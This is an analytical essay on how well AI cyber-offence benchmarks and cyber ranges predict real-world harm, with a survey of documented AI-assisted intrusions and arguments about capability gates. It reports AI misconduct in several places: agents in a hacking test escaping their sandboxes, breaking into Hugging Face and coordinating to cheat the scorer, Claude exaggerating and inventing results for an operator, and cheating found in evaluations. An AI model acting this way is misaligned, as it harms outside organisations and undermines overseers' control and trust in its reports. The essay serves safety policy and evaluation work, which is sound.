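The surplus of public exploits also only partly matches the software that serious attackers target. Eight of the ten flaws with the most public exploits in 2025 were in open-source projects, while ransomware groups and state hackers more often attacked business software. A third of the new flaws that ransomware groups used had no public or commercial exploit as of January 2026, so the groups must have written or bought their own. Another exploit for a popular open-source project therefore adds little, but one for a business product could give a gang an attack that isn't publicly available.

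ExploitBench and ExploitGym are both biased towards open-source software. Neither covers Windows or iPhones or concentrates on the website plugins and firewalls that attackers favour. A high score therefore doesn't directly show that a model can attack the systems criminals target. It may still be good evidence of that ability, because models are getting better at understanding programs without their source code. On SRE-Bench, which tests that skill on private programs, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and Sol solved 55.9%.

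Records of actual attacks don't yet show how well exploit-writing skill predicts harm. Models' exploit scores rose enormously in the first half of 2026, while VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. But Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI's safety filters stopped GPT-5.5 from making any progress on exploits in Wang and colleagues' test. The small rise could mean that exploit-writing skill has little effect on harm, or that these restrictions worked.

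A strict gate would also hurt defenders, who need exploits to rank flaws and, as Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) notes, to develop patches. In one ExploitGym task, the flaw crashed only a developer version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal one, so a busy maintainer might well have ranked it last. GPT-5.4 used the flaw to take full control of the program with the defences off, but failed with them on. From this, the maintainer would learn that the flaw was serious and that the existing defences stopped this attack.

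Working exploits are especially valuable evidence when maintainers have thousands of AI-written reports to sort. In Project Glasswing, they would have resolved many disagreements over severity. Vetted access helps established security teams, but someone who maintains a small open-source project at weekends may never apply for it.

### Which exploits justify a gate

Known flaws in ordinary software cause much of today's harm, but a gate on a model's ability to exploit them would prevent little of it, because exploits for the easy flaws are plentiful and the skill is no longer rare. OpenAI retired CVE-Bench, a test built on known flaws in web applications, because its recent models scored too close to the maximum. A gate set at that level would catch almost every strong model. Speed could still matter, because a reliable exploit for a new firewall flaw would reach many more victims on the day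 of the patch than a month later. A gate on this skill should measure how long a model takes to exploit newly disclosed flaws in internet-facing products, which none of the three tests measures directly.

Skill at writing exploits for known flaws in hardened software is a modest predictor of harm. Browsers usually update themselves, which leaves attackers little time, and an exploit for V8 alone doesn't get past the browser's other protections. ExploitBench was once an excellent measure of technical progress, but a perfect score on it doesn't imply many victims.

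The case for a gate is strongest for zero-days in ordinary business software. Nobody can download an exploit for a flaw that isn't public, prompt patching doesn't help, and one exploit can reach thousands of companies, as CL0P's campaigns showed. Ransomware groups want such exploits. Condon and colleagues report that 56.4% of the new flaws in 2025 ransomware attacks were discovered because criminals were already using them as zero-days. A model that produced these exploits for a few thousand dollars would let gangs that can't afford to buy them use CL0P's method. Such a model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it, so the gate should test both skills together, on current software with its defences on.

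The states that use zero-days in hardened systems already have expert teams, so a model may help them less than it helps everyone else, and these attacks usually have few victims. But a single exploit for a major browser or operating system could be extremely damaging in the hands of a group that could not have built it alone. Astra's two successes in OpenAI's trials are enough reason to take that possibility seriously. The argument for a gate here rests on the damage one attack could do, because known attacks are too few and too well hidden to show how often a more capable model would lead to one.

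## How well does the ability to run a whole attack predict harm?

An exploit for Parcel gets the criminals onto one of the hospital's machines, but they still have to get from there to the patient records. For gangs that pick easy victims, this step is most of the work of an attack. A model that could do it reliably might therefore lead to more attacks than a model that wrote better exploits.

### What a cyber range adds

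Many tests of cyber skill are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a large set of them. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

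A cyber range is a whole simulated network, so the model also has to plan a route through it. It has to link the steps, since a password from one machine may only become useful hours later on another. When a step fails, it has to detect the failure and try something else.

Small differences in these abilities have large effects. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model passes each one 94% of the time. If one failure ends the attack, the model finishes only 14% of its runs. If it detects each failure and retries once with the same odds, it finishes 89%. Two models with identical scores on individual tasks can therefore perform very differently on a cyber range.

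### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, simulates a small company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside.

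In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps per run, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later also finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs.

At a success rate of three in ten, a gang that attacked 50 hospitals as weakly defended as this network could expect to reach its goal in 15 of them. The same rate would be poor for a spy agency with a single target.

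AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computers that control machinery. Mythos Preview initially failed it, but because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, the failure revealed little about its skill with machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A developer that tested only the first version would have missed this improvement, so a gate has to cover later versions of a model as well as new models.

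Neither range had defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. Still, many ransomware victims probably have networks like that.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find in its earlier ranges, but it didn't plant one in Zero Energy.

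The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and software on the machines monitors for malicious activity. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

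The models started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no account on it. AISI gave them one goal, to gain administrative control of the research section, and no other guidance.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
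| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain challenging for much longer.

How the models succeeded matters at least as much as their score. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Zero Energy had no planted weakness to find, so the models had to do original security research as well as plan and link the steps. That makes it closer to a test of the whole chain than of orchestration alone.

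AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models. The results fit the operations part of that threshold fairly well, since the models received only a broad goal and devised their own methods. The weaker part of the argument is the claim that the network was a hardened target.

### How Zero Energy differs from a real company

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get Astra to do, as *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out. This limits what the results imply for a deployment gate, but it matters much less for a testing gate, which concerns what the model itself can do.

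The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alerts. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 15 hours, which might have given an attentive security team time to notice the intruder and cut it off. AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches issued from September onwards.

A mistake in the router's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, because they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Getting in is often the hardest part for organised groups that attack large companies, and Zero Energy tested little of it. The results are therefore much better evidence of what a model can do once it has some access than of whether it can break in.

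Other differences could make a real company easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which a model would have to deal with at most companies. But it also has no staff to deceive and no forgotten, unpatched machines. The goal was narrow too, since the models had to gain control of a research network but not find and copy valuable files. On the other hand, AISI notes that a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance might have improved the results. It did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

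The absence of defenders is probably the most serious of these limits. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on simulated networks with and without active AI defenders. Depending on the network, the attacker's success rate was between 41% and 100% without defenders and between 0% and 55% with them. In a military scenario, it took control of all 16 machines without defenders and none with them. On a company network with defenders, it advanced a third as fast and took 45% fewer machines.

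Those results may overstate how well the defenders did. Some of the attacks were limited to an hour, the tests predate Astra, and several of the researchers work for a company that develops security AI. Having a defender also didn't always limit the damage. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one did, but it locked itself out and failed to replace the stolen passwords. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as when nobody was defending.

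### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The agency called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

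This advice is mostly about keeping attackers out, though Zero Energy tested getting in less than any other part of an attack. The advice still makes sense, because an organisation that can't stop a model inside its network has more reason to keep it out. But most organisations are far from able to patch within hours, and are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers are known to use.

### Single skills and long scenarios

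Irregular's CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which a model must plan, adapt and recover from failures. Irregular also gave the same models 22 shorter challenges, each testing one skill, so its results show how well the separate skills predict success at a longer operation.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
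| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Sol scored close to the maximum on two of the three single-skill tests but succeeded in only about a quarter of its attempts at the scenarios. Astra scored 6 and 15 points higher than Sol on those two tests and more than doubled Sol's score on the scenarios. Sol would have seemed nearly as capable as Astra on the single-skill tests alone.

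Models can also still improve on the scenarios. Astra solved one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved, but it often failed scenarios it was capable of finishing.

### Is avoiding detection a fourth component?

Evasion was the only skill that barely improved between the two models. According to Irregular, Astra solved 20 of the 22 single-skill challenges at least once. Since it averaged 100% on the other two skills, the two challenges it never solved must have tested evasion. The low score may mean that the evasion challenges were harder, and with so few of them, a modest improvement could go unnoticed. But the evasion score clearly did not rise as the scenario score did.

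That is the best reason to treat evasion as a separate component. If a skill can stay the same while the others improve, a combined score will misrepresent it. A range without penalties for alerts doesn't measure evasion, so a model could solve The Last Ones while setting off every alarm.

How much evasion adds to harm depends on the attacker and the victim. The spies behind the BRICKSTORM intrusions stayed hidden for more than a year on average, which required great skill at avoiding detection. A ransomware gang may need to stay hidden for only a few hours before it demands money, and it hardly needs to hide at a clinic where nobody reads the alerts.

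In the formula H = A × P × L, evasion raises P, the chance of success, at organisations that monitor their networks, but has little effect elsewhere. It also does no harm by itself, because hiding is only useful to someone already carrying out an attack. So it seems better to count evasion as part of orchestration but report its score separately. On present results, models like Astra mainly threaten organisations that don't monitor their networks. If the evasion score rose to the level of the others, the same performance on an undefended range would indicate a much greater threat to organisations that do.

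### How the budget changes the score

A model's result on a range depends heavily on how long testers let it work, which they usually control by limiting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. A limit of 50 million, generous compared with most tests, would have cut off at least half of its successful runs.

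The same problem affects shorter tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular on models released up to November 2025. The models failed about 8% of AISI's tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens but could solve them with 50 million. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit hides the most capability in the models most likely to be dangerous.

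A tight token limit can keep a model below a gate's threshold that it would otherwise cross. AISI's example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A determined attacker would choose the larger budget, since the average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost only about $10.

Irregular suggests using the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $85 and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $283. As the budget increases, the cost per success falls at first because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a reasonable estimate of what an efficient attacker would pay. It is probably too low for real attacks, since a failed attempt may alert the victim and the attacker may not get another.

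Testers should also read the records of successful runs before they trust a score. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### How fast the skill is growing

AISI tracks progress on its narrower tasks by estimating how long each would take a human expert, then finding the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, this time horizon was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

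In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

The trend also depends on the token budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A horizon that doubles every five months with the smaller budget would double about every three months with the larger one.

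These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Six tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12, so a 14-hour horizon is probably longer than any task in the test. The speed of the trend is more certain than the exact length of the horizon, because leaving out any one of the earlier models keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

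AISI also used isolated exercises, because it had too few ranges to calculate a trend. The time horizon therefore shows how long a model can work productively on a security problem, which is necessary for running a whole attack but not the same as being able to run one.

### The case for gating on orchestration

One argument for this gate is that a model able to run a whole attack could replace expensive labour. In the invented example of the gang with a publicly known flaw, replacing the labour with a $168 model run would cut the cost per target from $5,200 to $368, making small clinics profitable to attack. The real saving would be smaller, because somebody still has to set up the attack, get around the model's safeguards and collect the money. But Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit developer costs $805 a day, so $168 would pay for less than two hours of that work.

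A gate on the ability to run a whole attack also covers attacks that need no new flaw. Most breaches begin without an exploited vulnerability, and gates on discovery or exploit development would miss a model that could do its damage with just a stolen password. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, none of which used new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

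A range can also reveal danger that a developer did not intend to create. AISI thinks that attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The trends fit this view, as results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, close to AISI's 4.7 months for cyber tasks. A company that avoided training its model to hack could still end up with one that runs attacks well, and tests of specialised security knowledge might not show it.

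### The case against

A gate that depends on complete attacks may give very little warning. Sol failed every run on the Zero Energy range, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved every run that finished. AISI published these results on December 1, three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. By then, OpenAI had already rated the model Critical, mainly because of its exploits. The delay was partly due to the five months it took to build the range, but a gate needs a test that is ready when the model is.

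A late warning leaves defenders less time to prepare before other developers catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in mid-2026. AISI does not predict that open-weight models will match the closed models' more recent jumps. If the gap held, defenders would have about half a year between a closed model's first complete attack on a hardened range and the release of a downloadable model that could do the same.

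The difference between ranges and defended networks is a strong objection when the gate is meant to protect large companies with good security teams. No public result shows that a model can beat such a team, and the experiments with AI defenders suggest that active defence can make a large difference. The objection is weaker for small organisations, because a clinic without a security team is more like the range The Last Ones than a well-defended bank.

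The most serious problem with a pass-or-fail test is that human operators can supply the steps a model can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps in The Last Ones on average, but at the time it had never finished all of them. If the steps were equally long, it would have saved a skilled attacker about 10 of the 20 hours the attack takes. Mythos Preview would have saved nearly 14, although it finished only 3 runs in 10. The later steps are probably harder, so the true savings may be smaller. Even so, a test that counted only complete attacks would class Opus 4.6 as harmless when it could already have let a competent gang attack up to twice as many networks.

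Counting steps reduces this problem and gives earlier warning, but it doesn't show why a model stopped. AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. An operator can easily make up for a missing skill by doing that step. Trouble with long plans is harder to fix because the operator would have to supervise the model throughout, which would use up much of the labour the model was supposed to save.

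A release rule based on the ability to run a whole attack is also hard to turn into safeguards. A filter can detect a request to write an exploit, but much of what an attacker does inside a network looks like ordinary administration. Blocking requests for that work would also hinder system administrators and security teams testing their own defences.

Despite these problems, orchestration is probably the best predictor of harm to ordinary organisations, because it covers the work that limits most attacks. The gate should depend on the share of an attack that a model can complete with as large a budget as an attacker would pay for, and a model should not have to complete a whole attack to trigger it. The evidence is much weaker for well-defended organisations, and it will stay weak until evaluators regularly test models against defenders who respond to the attack.

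## What have attackers actually used AI for?

Attackers have used AI against real organisations since at least mid-2025, and AI companies, security firms and governments have published accounts of some of these operations. The attackers mostly used AI for orchestration, but in a few cases it also helped them write an exploit or find an unknown flaw.

### Attacks that AI largely ran

One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for ways in, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks and sorted the stolen data. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes for amounts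 from $75,000 to $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Only "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Nearly all the tools were open-source, so the group's main technical contribution was the system that connected them.

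If people did only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same team could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check everything Claude reported. It often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a major discovery.

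Attackers have frequently targeted governments since then. Trend Micro found that one group compromised six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025, and January 4, 2026, using an AI agent from the break-in onwards.

In the best-known case, AI agents mapped 21 government systems in Taiwan, got into 85 accounts and copied about 2,500 personnel records in July 2026. Those figures come from Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack, and appear in CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). In *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Tenable dates the attack to July 1–4 and says it could not trace the campaign to any single catalogued flaw. The agents relied on weak passwords and badly configured systems, and looked up attack techniques in public sources as they went. Taiwan's cybersecurity institute began issuing warnings on July 20, more than two weeks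 after the attack ended.

People disagree about how autonomous the attack was. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes it is the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry described a mix of manual work and AI agents. The security researcher Cris Thomas pointed out that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The ministry and Thomas are probably right, but the difference matters little for predicting harm. Choosing a target takes minutes, and the agents did the work that limits how many networks an attacker can attack.

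Criminals have used AI in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and, through it, took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same attacker collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Most of the affiliates' intrusions began with stolen or exposed credentials. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports another case, in which a criminal's agents took thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

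A lone French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the activist broke into at least 14 of them. The activist accessed the AI with stolen keys, so other people paid for it. The activist also used stolen records to build a search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement.

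AI has helped attackers stay hidden too. A group that Anthropic connects to Russian intelligence had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rewrite any that was recognised until it no longer was. This is a narrower skill than hiding from an alert security team, but it weakens a defence that many organisations depend on. The group did this without Anthropic's most capable models.

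### Exploits and unknown flaws

Attackers have also used AI to exploit flaws that were already public. A North Korean group sent a model thousands of prompts to analyse catalogued flaws and check whether demonstration exploits worked, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google thinks building up so many exploits without AI would have been impractical for the group.

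By November 2026, Google had found a more automated system. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that it studies security patches and generates exploits from them. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) adds that it attacked systems without human input. The criminals in the Parcel example did this work by hand. The discovery also supports Google's earlier suggestion that AI might help explain why attackers are exploiting more published flaws, although one such system can't account for a near-tripling.

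Cases involving unknown flaws are rarer. In May 2026, Google reported finding, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second step of a login, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular tool for managing servers. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once, but Google found it first and told the tool's maker.

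Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the exploit too. Still, the model seems to have found a flaw that ordinary scanning tools tend to miss. The programmer had built a mistaken assumption about trust into the login, which caused no crashes or visible errors.

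A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran the largest known effort to find flaws with AI. According to Anthropic, the group had Claude search for flaws and write exploits around the clock. It found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances in one month. It also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product on its own test machines. Firewalls and similar devices are among the products attackers hit most, so this research was closer to everyday harm than research on browser exploits is.

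Anthropic saw the group try to exploit the same kinds of appliance at several government organisations, but does not report that the group gained access through any of the new flaws. The group targeted about 50 organisations and gained some of its access through weak or stolen passwords.

In November 2026, AI agents directed by suspected Chinese hackers used a zero-day in an attack on a university server running MONAI Label, an AI tool for medical images. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the agents gained full control of the server and that no patched version of the software was available. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents had already spent a day failing to break in. They were running on Cairn, a free system designed for authorised security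 tests.

### What changed, and would it have happened anyway?

Nobody can rerun these attacks without AI, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

| Case | Component AI supplied | Main change | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Orchestration | More victims per attacker | Probably some of the attacks |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Mainly orchestration | More targets at once | Probably, with fewer targets |
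| Taiwan, July 2026 | Orchestration | Speed | Probably, but more slowly |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Orchestration | Speed and number of victims | Probably, but more slowly |
| Lone activist, 2026 | Orchestration and exploit development | Less skill and labour needed | Probably not on this scale |
| Criminals' login exploit, 2026 | Discovery and exploit development | Possible new access | Unclear, and the plan failed |
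| Chinese-speaking research group, 2026 | All three | A larger supply of exploits | The research probably not, some intrusions yes |
| Medical-imaging server, 2026 | All three | New access | Probably not by this route |

In most of the orchestration cases, an ordinary attacker could have used the same weaknesses. Given enough time, somebody would probably have guessed or stolen the same passwords. But attackers without AI don't have time to try every weak organisation, so many of the victims might never have been attacked. The activist's campaign is the best evidence that AI can cause attacks that wouldn't otherwise have happened, as well as speed up those that would, because political activists rarely have a team of programmers and intruders.

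In four of the cases, AI helped find or exploit a previously unknown flaw. The confirmed damage from those flaws is small. The activist used a previously undocumented WordPress flaw against at least four websites, with an exploit that Claude helped write. The agents in the medical-imaging case took over one server. The activist's largest reported theft, of about 140,000 records, was through an exposed search page, not the new flaw.

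Four cases are far too few to estimate how often a model that finds zero-days leads to harm, but they show that the skill is useful in real attacks. The medical-imaging case is particularly important because the agents apparently got in only after other approaches had failed, which is when finding zero-days should matter most.

Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found, so the AI's autonomy is not a good guide to severity in these cases.

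### Most misuse is more ordinary

Publishers choose striking cases, and Anthropic says the ones in its 2026 report are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture, covering 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Attackers used 560 of these accounts to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, to move from one machine to another inside a network.

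Attackers usually run malware after getting into a system, so it belongs to orchestration in the three-part scheme. But writing a tool for an attack is very different from carrying out the attack, and most of these people still did the later stages themselves or never reached them.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Accounts that used Claude to move through networks had the highest average score of any group. But the score includes how much the model contributed to the harm, so using the model inside a victim's network tends to raise the score.

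The Chinese espionage group received the maximum score, although it used only 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Unlike those accounts, it had connected its techniques into one operation. A test that only counted the techniques a model knew would not detect this difference.

### What the record leaves out

Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and long operations are the easiest to notice. In the espionage case, the attack's persistence eventually led to its detection. An attacker who asks a model to check a few files for mistakes looks like any other programmer, and one who runs an open-weight model on a private computer doesn't appear in an AI company's logs.

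*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) shows that discovering a vulnerability can leave little trace. Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, took six hours to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use, with the help of two free AI models. The flaw became public only because Otto reported it, which a criminal would not have done.

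Several other operations came to light because the attackers were careless. The security company Hunt.io learned of an attack on Thailand's finance ministry in July 2026 because the attacker had left a server open to the public, according to *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*. Tenable describes a lone operator who used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to search for vulnerable systems automatically, but whose confirmed break-ins were manual. Researchers found this person through a configuration mistake that exposed the operator's working files.

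Identifying AI-written code is also uncertain. Google based its judgement about the login exploit partly on the code's textbook style, its many explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. A more careful criminal could remove those clues in a few minutes, so future records may leave out the most competent users of AI.

In all of Anthropic's 2026 intrusion cases, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and points to the safeguards on Mythos. If the safeguards worked, the cases are weak evidence of what attackers would do with unrestricted access to the strongest models.

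The publishers also have commercial interests. Dream and Tenable sell security products, and Anthropic sells a model it recommends for defence. Their direct observations still deserve weight, especially when a government confirms an attack, as Taiwan did. Broad claims, such as Tenable's that the barrier to this kind of attack is "collapsing", deserve more caution. One of the seven incidents behind Tenable's analysis involved no attacker, only a model that escaped from a safety test.

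Together, these biases probably make orchestration look more dominant than it is. Anthropic thinks AI's help across a whole attack is a bigger risk than its ability to write exploits, but that is also the kind of misuse Anthropic is best placed to see. Counts of exploited zero-days offer a partial check, because they don't depend on AI companies detecting misuse. At least up to the summer of 2026, those counts had not risen enough to suggest that attackers were widely using AI to find zero-days without being noticed.

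### Has AI increased the number of attacks?

Sceptics can argue that AI has not transformed hacking. Anthropic described the attacks in its 2026 cases as "familiar", using stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing. Tenable likewise calls the methods "additive, not transformative". Exploited zero-days have not increased greatly either, apart from Google's high count for August. If AI had transformed hacking, one might expect attackers to be exploiting more new flaws by now.

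Some experts also think that AI companies exaggerate. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several of them. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He complained that it did not explain how the swarm would survive or escape the police. That is a reasonable objection to a prediction of disaster, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary attacks have increased.

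The reply to the sceptics is that orchestration should increase the scale of attacks before it changes their methods. An attacker who can work through ten times as many networks will start with the easy ones, where old flaws and stolen passwords are enough. Lists of exploited flaws would barely show this. They count a flaw once whether attackers use it against one hospital or a thousand, so the count could stay flat even if the number of victims rose sharply.

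The reply is a possible explanation for why the increase might be hard to see, but it isn't evidence of an increase. Attack counts don't help much either. Taiwan's government recorded an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, up 6% on the year before. Most of these must be automated probes, and an operation that broke into 85 accounts would barely change the total. The NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks is more relevant, but some of it may come from attackers who switched to AI without attacking more people.

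AI has very probably increased how many organisations some individual attackers can reach. The reach of the activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates is hard to explain otherwise. It is still unknown whether AI has increased the total number of victims. Counting each attacker's victims before and after they began using AI would provide much better evidence than another count of exploited flaws.

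## What should decide how dangerous models are tested?

AI models can also do harm when no attacker is using them. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skill, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. Restricting who may use a released model does nothing to prevent this. The tests often take place before release, and testers usually turn off the safety filters to find out what the model can do without them. A model can therefore be more dangerous in a test than in public use. OpenAI believes, from checks it ran afterwards, that the protections on its public products would have prevented the largest of these incidents.

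### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents taking the ExploitGym test at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never planned to release.

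The agents were looking for ways to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which counted about 1,200 agents. The agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. That work was pointless because, although they had read that the scorer checked how a model got its answer, OpenAI's version didn't.

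The isolation failed because the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and that service had flaws nobody knew about. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not grasp how serious this was. They repaired the service and restarted the tests. OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

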